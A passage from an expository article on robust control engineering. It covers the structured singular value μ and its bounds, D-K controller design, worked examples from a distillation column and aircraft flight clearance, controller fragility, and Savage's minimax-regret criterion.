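which is zero when the first channel is 50% too strong and the second 50% too weak. No smaller pair will do, so μ = 2. Both eigenvalues of $M$ are zero, so an error common to both channels never destabilises the loop, whatever its size. The largest singular value is 10.1, so if errors may spill between channels, one of about 0.1 is enough.

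Unlike the largest singular value, μ is not a norm, because μ of a sum of matrices can exceed the sum of their μ values. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) and the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0) each send signals in only one direction, and each has μ = 0 for independent errors. Their sum sends signals in both directions and has μ = 1. An engineer therefore cannot check two subsystems separately and conclude that they are safe together.

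For a whole loop, the engineer computes μ at each frequency and plots the result. Doyle stated the structured counterpart of the unstructured theorem. If $M$ is stable by itself, the loop is stable for every permitted Δ with $\bar\sigma(\Delta) < 1$ if and only if μ is at most 1 at every frequency. If the plot peaks at 0.5, the loop tolerates errors up to twice the specified size.

### Scaling away the excess

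The definition is a poor recipe for computation, because the search for the smallest harmful Δ can get stuck at a point that is merely better than its neighbours. Engineers compute an upper bound by changing units instead. Let $D$ be a positive diagonal matrix that multiplies all the signals of one full block by the same number. Such a matrix commutes with every permitted Δ, meaning that $D\Delta = \Delta D$, and therefore

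$$\det(I - M\Delta) = \det(I - MD^{-1}\Delta D) = \det(I - DMD^{-1}\Delta).$$

The determinants vanish for the same errors, so $M$ and $DMD^{-1}$ have the same μ. They generally have different largest singular values, each of which is an upper bound on μ. The engineer can take the lowest:

$$\mu_{\mathbf{\Delta}}(M) \le \inf_D \bar\sigma(DMD^{-1}).$$

The matrix $T$ with rows (0.5, 250) and (0, 0.5) had a tolerance of 2 for independent errors but only 0.004 for arbitrary ones. The scaling $D = \mathrm{diag}(d, 1)$ leaves its diagonal unchanged and turns 250 into $250d$, so the largest singular value becomes $\tfrac12\big(250d + \sqrt{(250d)^2 + 1}\big)$.

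| $d$ | Upper right entry | Largest singular value | Guaranteed tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 250.0 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 25.0 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 2.5 | 2.60 | 0.39 |
| 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.640 | 1.56 |
| 0.0001 | 0.025 | 0.513 | 1.95 |

The upper bound approaches 0.5 without reaching it. The spectral radius, a lower bound on μ, is also 0.5, so μ is exactly 0.5. If Δ may be any matrix, however, only multiples of the identity commute with all permitted errors. Scaling by them leaves $T$ unchanged, so the upper bound stays at 250.

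Finding the best $D$ is an easy kind of search. The condition $\bar\sigma(DMD^{-1}) < \beta$ says the same thing as

$$M^*XM - \beta^2X < 0, \qquad X = D^2,$$

where the inequality means that all eigenvalues of the left side are negative. Because $X$ enters linearly, any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution. The solutions thus form a convex set, and a downhill search cannot get trapped.

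Trial errors give a lower bound on μ. For every permitted $Q$ that preserves the length of vectors, $\rho(QM)$ is at most μ, and Doyle proved that the best such $Q$ attains μ exactly. For the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (−0.1, −1), reversing the sign of the second channel gives a spectral radius of 2, and the scaling $d = 0.1$ also lowers the upper bound to 2. In larger problems, the search for $Q$ can stop at a local maximum below μ. Packard and Doyle describe an iteration that combines the standard methods for eigenvalues and singular values. They report that universities and industry used it extensively, although it occasionally failed to converge or settled on a value below μ. When it works, it also gives the harmful error. If the two bounds nearly agree, the engineer knows μ well enough, and a wide gap is a reason to restart the search.

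Engineers relied on these bounds before anyone had proved much about them. At Honeywell, Joe Wall and others regularly approximated the best $D$ with a simple older algorithm by Osborne, and found the upper and lower bounds within a few per cent of each other. The mathematician Raymond Redheffer had proved in 1959 that the upper bound is exact for two full blocks, but control engineers learned of his work only after the theory of μ was well developed.

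Michael Safonov worked on the same problem in parallel and had treated structured uncertainty as early as 1978. His 1982 paper on diagonally perturbed feedback systems appeared in the same journal issue as Doyle's main paper on μ. Its method for approximating the upper bound was somewhat less general, but Packard and Doyle rate it as comparable to Osborne's routine in speed and accuracy.

### Performance as a stability question

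A loop can be stable for every permitted model error and still track badly for some of them. Let $d$ stand for the disturbances and commands and $e$ for the tracking errors, scaled so that the target is a gain below 1 from $d$ to $e$. The unstructured theorem implies that a stable system has a gain below 1 exactly when it stays stable after $e$ is connected back to $d$ through any matrix $\Delta_p$ of size up to 1. This $\Delta_p$ is the fictitious perturbation from the lecture notes of Dahleh and colleagues, and it allows a single test to cover both stability and tracking.

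Divide $M$ into parts, with the index 1 for the channel from $d$ to $e$ and the index 2 for the signals of the real errors Δ. With Δ in place, the system from $d$ to $e$ is

$$F(\Delta) = M_{11} + M_{12}\Delta(I - M_{22}\Delta)^{-1}M_{21},$$

and the determinant for the enlarged loop factors:

$$\det\!\left(I - M\begin{pmatrix}\Delta_p & 0\\ 0 & \Delta\end{pmatrix}\right) = \det(I - M_{22}\Delta)\,\det\big(I - F(\Delta)\Delta_p\big).$$

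The factor $\det(I - M_{22}\Delta)$ vanishes when the real error alone destabilises the loop. The other factor can vanish for a $\Delta_p$ of size up to 1 only if the gain of $F(\Delta)$ is at least 1. The left side is nonzero for all pairs of size up to 1 if and only if the loop is stable and meets its target for every permitted Δ. Robust performance is therefore equivalent to μ < 1 at every frequency, where μ is computed for the enlarged structure.

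Doyle called this theorem "the real payoff for using μ". Even if the plant has a single, unstructured error, adding the performance block gives Δ two blocks. This is why Stein needed μ for an exact condition when his specifications were not round. The formula $|W_1T| + |W_2S| \le 1$ for a loop with one command and one output also follows from the theorem, because $M$ has rank one there, as it does for the spring, and μ is then the sum of the sizes of its diagonal entries.

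Suppose that μ peaks at 1.25 on a performance plot. The gain is then guaranteed to stay within 1.25 times the target for errors up to 1/1.25, or 80%, of the specified size. For errors of full size, the gain may exceed 1.25 times the target. To find the worst gain at full size, Packard and Doyle scale the performance channel by a factor $\alpha$ and adjust $\alpha$ until μ equals 1. The worst gain is then $1/\alpha$.

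### Designing a controller with D-K iteration

So far the controller has been fixed. To design one, Doyle proposed minimising the scaled bound over both the controller $K$ and the scaling $D$:

$$\min_{K,\,D}\ \big\|D\,F(P,K)\,D^{-1}\big\|_\infty,$$

where $F(P,K)$ is the matrix $M$ that results when the controller $K$ closes the loop around the plant and its weights, $P$. The designer alternates between the two unknowns:

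1. Hold $D$ fixed and find the controller that minimises the peak singular value. This is an $H_\infty$ design problem, which standard software solves.
2. Hold $K$ fixed and find the best $D$ at each frequency, by the convex search described above.
3. Fit a stable system with a stable inverse to those values of $D$, and return to the controller.

Each half of the problem is tractable, and Doyle reported in 1985 that the method had succeeded on several examples. Its weakness is that a problem can be convex in each unknown separately without being convex in both together. Doyle showed the consequence with one free number $q$ in place of a controller, an example that one can write with the matrix

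$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -q & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The best choice is $q = 0$, which gives μ = 1. For a fixed scaling $d$, however, the best $q$ is $d^2$, and for a fixed positive $q$ the best $d$ is $\sqrt q$, so the result of alternating between them depends entirely on the starting point. A designer who starts at $q = d = 1$ cannot improve the bound by changing either number alone, and stops at $\sqrt2$, about 41% above the optimum. Starting from $d = 0.5$ gives $q = 0.25$ and a bound of 1.12, after which the iteration again makes no progress.

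Doyle's remedy was to eliminate $q$. For each $d$ the best achievable bound is $\sqrt{1 + d^2}$, so the designer can lower $d$ directly towards zero and choose $q$ afterwards. He stated that the corresponding search for constant matrices was convex in the logarithm of $D$, which would have made the global optimum reachable at least in that simple setting. A later example by Packard and Doyle rules this out in general. They found a problem with three channels in which a scaling with entries $z_1$, $z_2$ and 1 (the squares of the entries of $D$) works if and only if

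$$z_1 + z_2 > 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{z_1} + \frac{1}{z_2} > 200.$$

Both (0.004, 3) and (3, 0.004) satisfy the conditions. Any path between them must cross the line $z_1 = z_2$, where the conditions would require $z_1$ to be both above 1 and below 0.01. The good scalings therefore form two separate narrow regions, which is impossible for a convex function, and a search that starts near one may never find the other. Designers can still use D-K iteration to improve a controller, but its failure to meet a specification does not prove that no controller could.

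### How far the scaled bound can stray

The scaled bound guarantees stability, so an engineer who relies on it is never unsafe (for errors inside the set), only too cautious. How much too cautious depends on the number and kind of blocks. Packard and Doyle collected proofs and counterexamples for complex errors:

| Repeated scalar blocks | Full blocks | Scaled bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2 or 3 | Always equal to μ |
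| 1 | 0 or 1 | Always equal to μ |
| 0 | 4 or more | Can exceed μ: 1 against 0.873 in a known case |
| 1 | 2 or more | Can exceed μ by a factor close to 2.41 |
| 2 or more | Any number | Can exceed μ by a factor close to 2.41 |

In Doyle's 1985 experiments with full blocks, the gap between the bound and μ never exceeded about 15%, regardless of the size of the matrix or the number of blocks. The four-block example in the table fits this pattern, with a gap of 14.5%. Doyle added that counterexamples might exist but be hard to find. Sergei Treil later proved that they do exist, and that no fixed factor limits the ratio between the bound and μ as the number of blocks grows. His proof does not conflict with the experiments, since the matrices engineers meet need not resemble the worst ones that can be constructed, but it means that 15% is not a guarantee.

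Doyle had less experience with repeated scalars, and in 1985 he thought the bound was probably nearly exact for them too. The factor of 2.41, which is $1 + \sqrt2$, shows that it is not. Repeated scalars also matter more in practice than the case of four full blocks, since any parameter that appears twice in the equations creates a repeated block.

### Errors that change while the system runs

One of the counterexamples with repeated scalars explains what the extra caution is for. Packard and Doyle consider a system with two variables that evolves in steps, and whose equations contain one unknown parameter $\delta$ of size at most 1 in two places. The other numbers in it are adjustable, and one convenient choice gives

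$$x_{k+1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \dfrac{1 - 0.5\delta}{1 + 0.5\delta} \\[2ex] 0.5\,\dfrac{1 + 0.5\delta}{1 - 0.5\delta} & 0 \end{pmatrix} x_k.$$

If $\delta$ is constant, the two fractions cancel over two steps and the state shrinks by half. The system is therefore stable for every permitted constant $\delta$, and μ is below 1. If $\delta$ instead alternates between 1 and −1, the state can grow by a factor of 4.5 every two steps. Starting from the state (1, 0), the step with $\delta = 1$ leads to (0, 1.5), and the step with $\delta = -1$ leads to (4.5, 0).

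The scaled bound for this system is at least 1, so the scaled test does not certify it. This result is too cautious if the parameter is fixed, but correct if it can switch at every step. A successful scaling gives a single measure of the state that shrinks at every step for every value of $\delta$, and therefore under any switching.

Packard and Doyle proved this direction in general: if a single scaling of the state equations passes the test, the system stays stable under any sequence of permitted errors. In 1993 they wrote that new results by Shamma and Megretskii suggested the converse, that if the test fails, some varying error destabilises the loop. In a 2001 lecture, Lall treated the converse as settled.

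This gives an engineer two versions of the test. A scaling that may vary with frequency comes closer to μ and suits fixed errors, but it supports no general conclusion about errors that vary over time. A scaling that must be the same at all frequencies covers arbitrary variation over time, even though a varying parameter can move a signal from one frequency to another. Parameters that drift slowly, as an aircraft's mass does while it burns fuel, are common and fall between these two cases. Packard and Doyle listed slow drift among the problems that needed more work. They also noted that the gap between the answers for fixed and varying errors can be arbitrarily large.

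### Real parameters and the cost of an exact answer

The spring's μ of 10.5 came from allowing complex errors, with phases that make the determinant vanish. But mass, stiffness and damping coefficient are real numbers, and with real errors the determinant vanishes only if the damping falls to zero. With a tolerance of 50%, this requires an error twice the specified size, so μ for real errors is 0.5. The complex calculation therefore overstates the danger by a factor of 21.

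Restricting errors to real numbers makes μ harder to compute and sometimes less trustworthy. *μ Analysis with Real Parametric Uncertainty* (Young, Newlin and Doyle, 1991) reviews both problems. μ for real errors can jump when the data change slightly, which casts doubt on the measure because models have finite precision. Suppose only the stiffness of the spring is uncertain, say by up to 100%. No real error can keep the mass oscillating at any positive frequency, so μ is zero there. At frequency zero, a spring with no stiffness left leaves the mass wherever it stops, and μ is 1. Someone who plotted μ only at positive frequencies, however finely, would conclude that no error of any size does harm. To avoid the jumps, Young and colleagues describe adding a little complex uncertainty to each real parameter. This is also realistic, because unmodelled dynamics always shift signals slightly in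 time. Robust performance tests avoid the jumps under mild conditions, because a performance block is complex.

The amount of computation required is the more lasting difficulty. Young and colleagues reported that computing μ exactly is NP-complete for real errors and for mixtures of real and complex ones. They concluded that looking for exact methods was futile even for problems with fewer than 100 real parameters. In a full treatment published in 1994, Braatz, Young, Doyle and Morari proved that even deciding whether μ reaches a given value is NP-hard in both cases.

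These results concern the hardest instances and leave room for good approximations. The complex upper bound remains valid for real errors, but it is often poor. Young and colleagues use a sharper one, which looks for the smallest $\beta$ such that

$$M^*XM + j(GM - M^*G) - \beta^2X \le 0$$

for some scaling $X$ and some real diagonal matrix $G$ that is zero outside the real blocks. The term with $G$ contributes nothing when the error is a real number, because the phases cancel, but it does contribute when the error is complex. It can therefore rule out harmful errors that exist only in the complex set. For matrices of rank one, such as the spring's, this bound equals μ under a technical condition. If $M$ is real and no real parameter repeats, on the other hand, $G$ brings no improvement at all.

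Young and colleagues found the bounds accurate enough for engineering in most trials, but not in a significant number of interesting cases. In those cases, they split the range of a parameter in two, computed the bounds on each half, discarded the halves that could not contain the worst case, and split again. This procedure, called branch and bound, becomes exponentially slow even on small problems if the bounds are crude, but they argued that good bounds should let it handle medium-sized problems.

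### A worst case over a smaller set

However accurately an engineer computes it, μ describes the single most harmful error in the set. Structure removes errors that cannot occur, but it does nothing about errors that can occur and hardly ever do. A system with many small independent errors makes this plain. Let

$$\dot x = -x + 0.1\,(\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots + \delta_{20})\,x,$$

so that each of twenty parts feeds back up to 10% of the signal, with either sign. The deviation stops dying away when the errors add up to 10. If every part errs by half its limit in the same direction, they do, so μ is 2 and the loop fails the test by a factor of two. The unstructured test also gives 2, since the largest singular value of this $M$ is 2, and knowing that the twenty errors are separate gains the engineer nothing.

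Now suppose that each part errs by its full limit, with the sign set by a fair coin toss. The errors add up to 10 or more only if at least fifteen of the twenty coins give the harmful sign, which has about a 2% chance. That figure assumes the tosses are independent. Twenty valves from the same faulty batch may all err the same way, and then 2 is the right number to design for. The permitted set contains both cases, and μ is the same for both because its definition does not involve probabilities.

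## Structured analysis in engineering practice: what it revealed and where structure misleads

The most harmful combination of errors depends on the plant. In the loop with twenty small errors, the worst case was all of them erring the same way, but in a distillation column it can be two errors of opposite sign. In *Robust Control of Ill-Conditioned Plants*, Skogestad, Morari and Doyle (1988) used such a column to show that μ does more than clear loops that the unstructured test wrongly rejects. One controller failed their μ analysis even though it met its stability and performance targets when they checked each separately.

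### A distillation column with two imperfect flows

A distillation column separates a mixture by boiling it, so that the lighter component collects at the top. In the example the feed is half light component, and the operators want a top product with 99% of it and a bottom product with 1%. They can adjust the reflux $L$, which is liquid sent back down from the top, and the boilup $V$, which is vapour sent up from the bottom. Small changes in these flows change the light component's share at the top ($y$) and bottom ($x$) according to

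$$\begin{pmatrix} dy \\ dx \end{pmatrix} = G\begin{pmatrix} dL \\ dV \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.878 & -0.864 \\ 1.082 & -1.096 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the column approaches the new values with a time constant of 75 minutes. Skogestad and colleagues admit that the model is very crude, but it keeps the feature they wanted to study. The singular values of $G$ are 1.972 and 0.0139, so its condition number, the ratio of the two, is 141.7.

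In the strong direction, reflux increases and boilup decreases, which changes how much material leaves at the top and how much at the bottom. Since the flow out of the top has to match the amount of light component in the feed, a small imbalance shifts both compositions a lot. In the weak direction, both flows increase, which circulates more material inside the column and makes both products slightly purer.

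An obvious controller multiplies the errors by $G^{-1}$ to cancel the plant's uneven response. On the model, if the operators ask for one more unit at the top and no change at the bottom, the top rises by one unit with a time constant of 1.43 minutes and the bottom doesn't change.

Calculated from $G^{-1}$, the flow increases needed to hold that change are 39.9 units of reflux and 39.4 of boilup, which differ by only 0.5. Suppose the reflux responds 20% too strongly and the boilup 20% too weakly, which Skogestad and colleagues consider a reasonable error for process control. The flows then rise by 47.9 and 31.5, so they differ by 16.4, about 32 times the intended difference. Without further correction, the compositions would settle at 14.8 and 17.3. Feedback prevents this, but in the simulation both compositions still reached about 6 before settling at the required 1 and 0.

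The general calculation takes one line. With relative errors $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ in the two flows, the plant is $G(I+\Delta)$, and the controller's $G^{-1}$ turns the loop into the intended one multiplied by $I + G\Delta G^{-1}$, where

$$G\Delta G^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 35.1\,\delta_1 - 34.1\,\delta_2 & -27.7\,\delta_1 + 27.7\,\delta_2 \\ 43.2\,\delta_1 - 43.2\,\delta_2 & -34.1\,\delta_1 + 35.1\,\delta_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

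If both errors are +20%, the off-diagonal entries vanish, the diagonal entries are 0.2, and the loop runs a little faster. If one is +20% and the other −20%, the entries range from 11 to 17 in size. An engineer who tested the controller by raising both flows together would find nothing wrong.

A stability test would not reveal the problem either. With the two errors opposite in sign, $I + G\Delta G^{-1}$ has eigenvalues 1.2 and 0.8, so the deviations grow very large but then decay at nearly the planned rate.

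### What μ showed about the column

Skogestad and colleagues then computed μ for several controllers. They allowed each flow an error of 20% for slow changes, growing to 100% for fast ones, and required tracking about as good as a first-order response with a time constant of 20 minutes. In the table, a μ value below 1 means the loop meets the specification.

| Inputs | Controller | Performance on the model | Stability with flow errors | Performance with flow errors |
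|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L$ and $V$ | Inverse-based | 0.50 | 0.53 | 5.78 |
| $L$ and $V$ | Inverse-based, lower gain | 0.50 | 0.20 | 3.29 |
| $L$ and $V$ | Two separate loops | 1.50 | 1.39 | 1.70 |
| $L$ and $V$ | From μ synthesis | 0.79 | 0.72 | 1.06 |
| $D$ and $V$ | Inverse-based | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| $D$ and $V$ | Inverse-based, lower gain | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| $D$ and $V$ | Two separate loops | 0.81 | 0.37 | 1.14 |

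The inverse-based controller in the first row passes the first two tests by a factor of nearly two but misses the combined target by a factor of almost six. Two separate loops do not correct for direction. They are hardly sensitive to the flow errors, but they take about 30 minutes to remove a disturbance in the weak direction, against 0.21 minutes in the strong direction. The controller from μ synthesis nearly meets the target. It compensates only partly for the difference between the column's strong and weak directions, with a condition number of 2.1 at low frequency.

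In the last three rows, the controller sets the flow $D$ of top product directly instead of the reflux, and the reflux follows from the material balance. The new plant matrix has rows (−0.878, 0.014) and (−1.082, −0.014). Its condition number is still 70.8, but $D$ now acts almost entirely in the strong direction and $V$ in the weak one, so an error in the boilup no longer disturbs the balance between top and bottom. With the same opposite errors of 20%, no entry of $G\Delta G^{-1}$ exceeds about 0.22. The model makes this arrangement look somewhat better than it is, because it leaves out the delay before a change in $D$ reaches the reflux.

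With $L$ and $V$ as inputs, μ is the same whether Δ is diagonal or a full matrix, so the danger was real even if the errors were independent. With $D$ and $V$, a full matrix raises μ for the inverse-based controller from about 0.95 to about 4.1, because it allows a change in boilup to alter $D$. An engineer who used the unstructured set would have rejected a good design.

The result also depends on where the errors enter. When Skogestad and colleagues moved the same 20% errors from the flows to the measured compositions, μ for the dangerous controller fell from 5.78 to 0.96. Modelling the errors on the wrong side of the plant would therefore have made this controller look acceptable.

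They also described the opposite mistake, which is to treat errors in the plant's own gains as independent. If the four entries of $G$ could vary independently, errors of 0.7% in each could make the matrix singular, and no controller could then steer both compositions. But the entries change together as operating conditions change, and a real column does not become singular. They warned more generally that errors an engineer lists separately may be correlated, which can make their worst combination impossible.

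They expected that engineers would rarely install the μ-optimal controller unchanged, and valued the μ method mainly for analysis and as a benchmark for what any linear controller could achieve.

### Flight tests and flight clearance

NASA compared both kinds of prediction with a flying aircraft. *Flight-Determined Stability Analysis of Multiple-Input-Multiple-Output Control Systems* (Burken, 1992) reports tests on the X-29A, an experimental jet with forward-swept wings. Its roll and yaw controls form a single loop with two commands, one to the ailerons and one to the rudder. A computer on the ground radioed a signal into each command in turn, and the signal's frequency fell from 40 to 0.1 radians per second in about 45 seconds. Burken used the recordings to calculate the matrix $I + L$ at each frequency, where $L$ describes one trip around the loop. The smallest singular value of $I + L$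 measures the loop's distance from instability and is zero when the loop is on the verge of instability.

At Mach 0.7 and 30,000 feet the lowest measured value was 0.72. From this Burken calculated the margins for both commands together: the gains could rise by a factor of about 3.8 or fall to about 0.58, or the phases could shift by 41 degrees. The unstructured prediction was about 0.65, which allows a gain increase by a factor of 2.7 or a phase shift of 35 degrees. The structured prediction was closer to the measurement, which Burken counted in its favour.

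That inference is weak. Burken applied the scaling only to the predictions, so the measured 0.72 is an unstructured value and should be compared with the unstructured prediction of 0.65. Model error could explain why the scaled prediction was closer. The best scaling was also close to the identity, so the two predictions could differ only slightly. The measured margin changed when the pilot varied one feedback gain by 20% in each direction, but the tests stopped well short of the edge of stability, so they could not show which prediction located it correctly. Their more useful result was that the computation took under 30 seconds, fast enough for engineers to check the margins between test points while the aircraft was in the air.

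Clearance is a harder test of the method, since a manufacturer has to show that a flight control law is safe for every combination of mass, balance and aerodynamic error. European companies checked this by testing every combination of the parameters' extreme values at a grid of flight conditions. The number of combinations doubles with each extra parameter, and the worst case may not be among them. In *µ-Tools for the Clearance of Flight Control Laws*, Bates, Mannchen and colleagues (2004) instead applied μ to a detailed model of a Harrier jump jet between 200 knots and hover, as part of a European project that included the main airframe manufacturers.

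The centre of gravity, the moment of inertia and three aerodynamic coefficients were uncertain. At three of the seven flight conditions, the worst combination of these parameters did not lie at the extremes. At one of those conditions, the three aerodynamic coefficients were at or near their limits, but the moment of inertia was only 9% of the way from the middle of its range to the limit, and the centre of gravity 14%. The standard procedure missed this combination and gave margins that were too favourable. At another condition, for errors in several loops at once, the standard procedure gave margins of 15.5 decibels and 41.2 degrees, while μ gave 13.97 and 37.9, though part of the gap came from a slightly stricter definition of the margin in the μ test. μ was also faster with more than eight uncertain parameters.

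Engineers usually compute μ at a list of frequencies, so they can miss a peak in μ that a lightly damped structure produces between two of them. On the Harrier model, a list of 50 frequencies missed the peak, and a list of 100, which did not contain the first 50, missed it by more. A direct search for the worst frequency by Bates and colleagues found a peak of 0.860. That was still below 1, but a list of frequencies could miss a peak above 1 in the same way. Bates and colleagues wrote that industry still faced two obstacles, building accurate models of this form for nonlinear aircraft and routinely computing tight bounds on μ.

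### Testing one loop at a time

The military specification's one-loop-at-a-time check also uses a structured set, in which every error but one is exactly zero. NASA's *Multi-loop Disk Margins* (2025), another lecture from its workshop on robust control, warns against relying on the check, and NASA's lecture on μ calls such a set "rarely, if ever, a good model". Engineers still use the check because it is quick and familiar. Pei and Newsom, in *Robust Stability Analysis of the Space Launch System Control Design*, describe it as the classical procedure and apply singular values to NASA's large rocket instead.

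A plant from the μ lecture shows how badly the habit can fail. It has two inputs, two outputs and a natural oscillation at 10 radians per second. Feed each output straight back to its own input, and let the two actuators be wrong by factors $1+\delta_1$ and $1+\delta_2$. The state then obeys

$$\dot x = \begin{pmatrix} -(1+\delta_1) & -10\,\delta_1 \\ 10\,\delta_2 & -(1+\delta_2) \end{pmatrix} x.$$

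If only the first actuator has a gain error, a fraction $\delta_1$, the eigenvalues are $-(1+\delta_1)$ and −1. The loop stays stable even if that actuator is a thousand times too strong or loses nearly all its strength. The same holds for the second. But if the first is 10% too strong and the second 10% too weak, the determinant is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so one eigenvalue is positive and the loop is unstable.

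In this plant, as in the column, the harmful errors have opposite signs, so a test that gives both actuators the same error misses them. With both 10% too strong, the determinant is 2.21 and the loop is comfortably stable. According to Bates and colleagues, clearance engineers usually applied identical offsets to all loops to keep the number of combinations down.

The unstructured test gives the right answer here. It puts the tolerance at $1/\sqrt{101}$, just under 10%, and a pair of independent errors of that size brings the loop to the limit of stability. With the lecture's own controller, however, the plant withstands 2.2 times the modelled errors. Those errors are 10% in the oscillation frequency and, at low frequency, 10% and 20% in the two actuators.

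Software now automates most of the setup and calculation. In NASA's examples, the engineer declares each uncertain parameter and its range, and the program assembles $M$ and Δ, computes lower and upper bounds on the margin, and returns a harmful combination of parameter values. For the controller with the tuned filter, which fails when the resonance is 3.7% too low, it returned a resonance of 12.51 radians per second and a damping ratio of 0.0097. With these values, the model produced an oscillation that neither grew nor died out. The computing time still depends on how the engineer writes the plant model. The first version of this model contained five copies of the uncertain frequency, and a simplified version with three shortened the computation.

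The program accounts only for errors that someone has declared, so leaving one out can hide a stability problem. For the distillation column under the inverse-based controller for $L$ and $V$, μ for stability is no higher than 0.35 with a 35% error in the time constants alone, and 0.53 with the flow errors alone. An analysis that included only one of these groups would therefore have found the loop stable for all the declared errors. With both in the set, Skogestad and colleagues found a μ of 4.77, so the loop is no longer guaranteed to stay stable. They treated the time-constant errors as complex numbers for convenience, which may overstate the danger.

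Recht (2026), in *Reticulating Splines*, makes the same point about robotics, where engineers train controllers in a simulator with randomly drawn parameters. He writes that someone who considers only independent errors can become convinced that a system is stable when it is "not remotely stable". An attacker poses a greater risk than a machine's own errors, because an attacker can look for what the engineer left out.

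### Controllers with errors of their own

All these analyses modelled errors in the plant and treated the controller as exact. In *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997) examined errors in the controller's own coefficients. Using published examples designed with the standard optimal and robust methods, including μ synthesis, they reported that vanishingly small changes in the coefficients could destabilise the loop.

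Mäkilä replied within about a year in *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Mäkilä, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998), objecting that the problem was well known, that the examples were badly chosen, and that a different criterion or implementation would fix the problem. Keel and Bhattacharyya disagreed with all three objections.

In Keel and Bhattacharyya's most startling example, a magnetic suspension controller designed by μ synthesis could supposedly tolerate a change of only $1.46 \times 10^{-13}$ per cent in its coefficients. Moreira and Basilio (2007), in *Fragility problem revisited*, traced this figure to the way Keel and Bhattacharyya had measured size. The 14 coefficients range from about 1,500 to about $8 \times 10^{17}$. The smallest destabilising change, measured as an ordinary distance, is about 1,180, and dividing it by the length of the whole coefficient vector gives the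 tiny percentage. But nearly all of that change falls on one coefficient, whose value is 1,468, and alters it by 80%. When Moreira and Basilio limited the change in each coefficient to a percentage of its own value, the tolerance was 6.58%.

So in this case the claim of fragility rested on an unstructured ball around numbers of very different sizes. This is the same mistake as in the generic test, which failed a loop because someone had recorded its output in centimetres.

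Another of the examples stays fragile under the better measure. Its controller was optimised to keep the loop stable under the largest possible increase in gain, and it allowed a factor of 3.5. Mäkilä had found that the published coefficients were also wrong. Even with corrected ones, a gain 0.35% too low destabilises the loop, and the coefficients tolerate errors of only 0.14%. The criterion covered only increases in gain, so the optimisation left almost no margin for decreases. Moreira and Basilio replaced it with a criterion that limits the peak of the sensitivity. The resulting controller has a single state and allows the gain to rise by 50% or fall by 25%, and its coefficients tolerate errors of 14.2%.

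Moreira and Basilio conclude that the criterion was at fault and not the optimisation method. That is fair but incomplete, because a designer has to notice a bad criterion before replacing it. Keel and Bhattacharyya had pointed out that their fragile loops usually had extremely poor gain and phase margins, so checking the margins, which takes a few minutes, would usually catch them. Doyle had recommended the same check for LQG designs.

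A tolerance of 0.14% is ample for a processor that stores sixteen digits but far too small for an engineer who adjusts gains by hand after installation. In *On the Fragility of High-Dimensional Controllers*, a short paper written for a 1998 conference, Abdallah and Pérez-Gonzalez expected the problem to grow with the number of coefficients, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. The outer tenth of the radius holds 19% of the volume in two dimensions and 77% in fourteen. This argument applies to a controller picked at random from such a ball, which is not how designers choose one, so it is a reason for care with complicated controllers and not a prediction about any one of them. The paper's other observation is easier to use. Engineers choose the form of the controller, so they know exactly where its errors can enter and can give those errors their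 own blocks in Δ.

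## Minimax regret: a different quantity to minimise

Structured uncertainty makes a worst-case design less cautious by removing impossible errors from the uncertainty set. Leonard Savage kept the same set but changed the quantity to minimise. He proposed the idea in a 1951 article and developed it in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In the revised edition, Savage (1972) judged an option by how much worse it turns out than the best option for the state that actually held.

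### Insurance that costs 99 to save 1

A shopkeeper keeps stock worth 100 in a cellar that may flood. She can leave it uninsured (option a) or pay a premium of 99 for full cover (option b).

| Option | Loss in a flood | Loss without a flood | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: no insurance | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| b: insurance | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

A shopkeeper who follows Wald's minimax criterion compares the worst losses, 100 without insurance and 99 with it, and insures. She saves 1 if the cellar floods and wastes 99 if it doesn't, so insuring pays on average only if the chance of a flood is above 99%.

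The regret of an option $d$ in a state $s$ is its loss minus the smallest loss that any option in a class $C$ would have given in that state:

$$R(d,s) = L(d,s) - \min_{d' \in C} L(d',s).$$

The class $C$ is the comparator, which for Savage contained exactly the options on offer. If there is a flood, the best option is insurance, which loses 99, so going uninsured has a regret of 1. If there is no flood, the best option loses nothing, so insurance has a regret of 99. The minimax regret criterion selects the option with the smallest worst-case regret, so a shopkeeper who follows it goes uninsured.

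Savage disliked the word "regret" because it sounded emotional and suggested that people always find out how large their mistake was. He called the quantity "loss" and Wald's loss "negative income". Most later writers kept "regret" and used "loss" in Wald's sense.

Minimax regret ignores probabilities, so it can be as odd as the criterion it replaces. Savage imagined an even-money bet that the internal combustion engine would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Taking the bet and refusing it have the same worst regret. If the person may randomise, which Savage allowed, the criterion recommends tossing a fair coin, although nearly everyone in 1954 would have wanted to bet against obsolescence. Savage thought the criterion acceptable only when the worst regret is small compared with the possible losses from other serious options. A person can then defend the safe choice to a friend with a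 hot tip by pointing out that it cannot go far wrong, while the tip might.

### An option that nobody takes

Now a third contract comes on the market (option c). It costs nothing and covers all flood damage, but it charges 1,000 if there is no flood.

| Option | Loss in a flood | Loss without a flood | Worst regret with a and b on offer | Worst regret with all three on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
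| a: no insurance | 100 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| b: insurance | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| c: new contract | 0 | 1,000 | not on offer | 1,000 |

The new contract has by far the largest worst-case regret, so the shopkeeper doesn't take it. But it lowers the best attainable loss in a flood from 99 to 0, which raises the regret of going uninsured from 1 to 100, so she now buys the insurance she rejected before. A criterion is menu dependent if the choice between two options can change when a third becomes available, even though nobody chooses the third.

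The reversal can occur even when the shopkeeper may randomise. With these numbers, she would go uninsured with probability 10/11 and take the new contract with probability 1/11, which limits her expected regret to 91. But if the new contract charges 10,000 instead of 1,000, her best choice is to insure with certainty, whereas before it came on the market she would have insured with a probability of only 1%.

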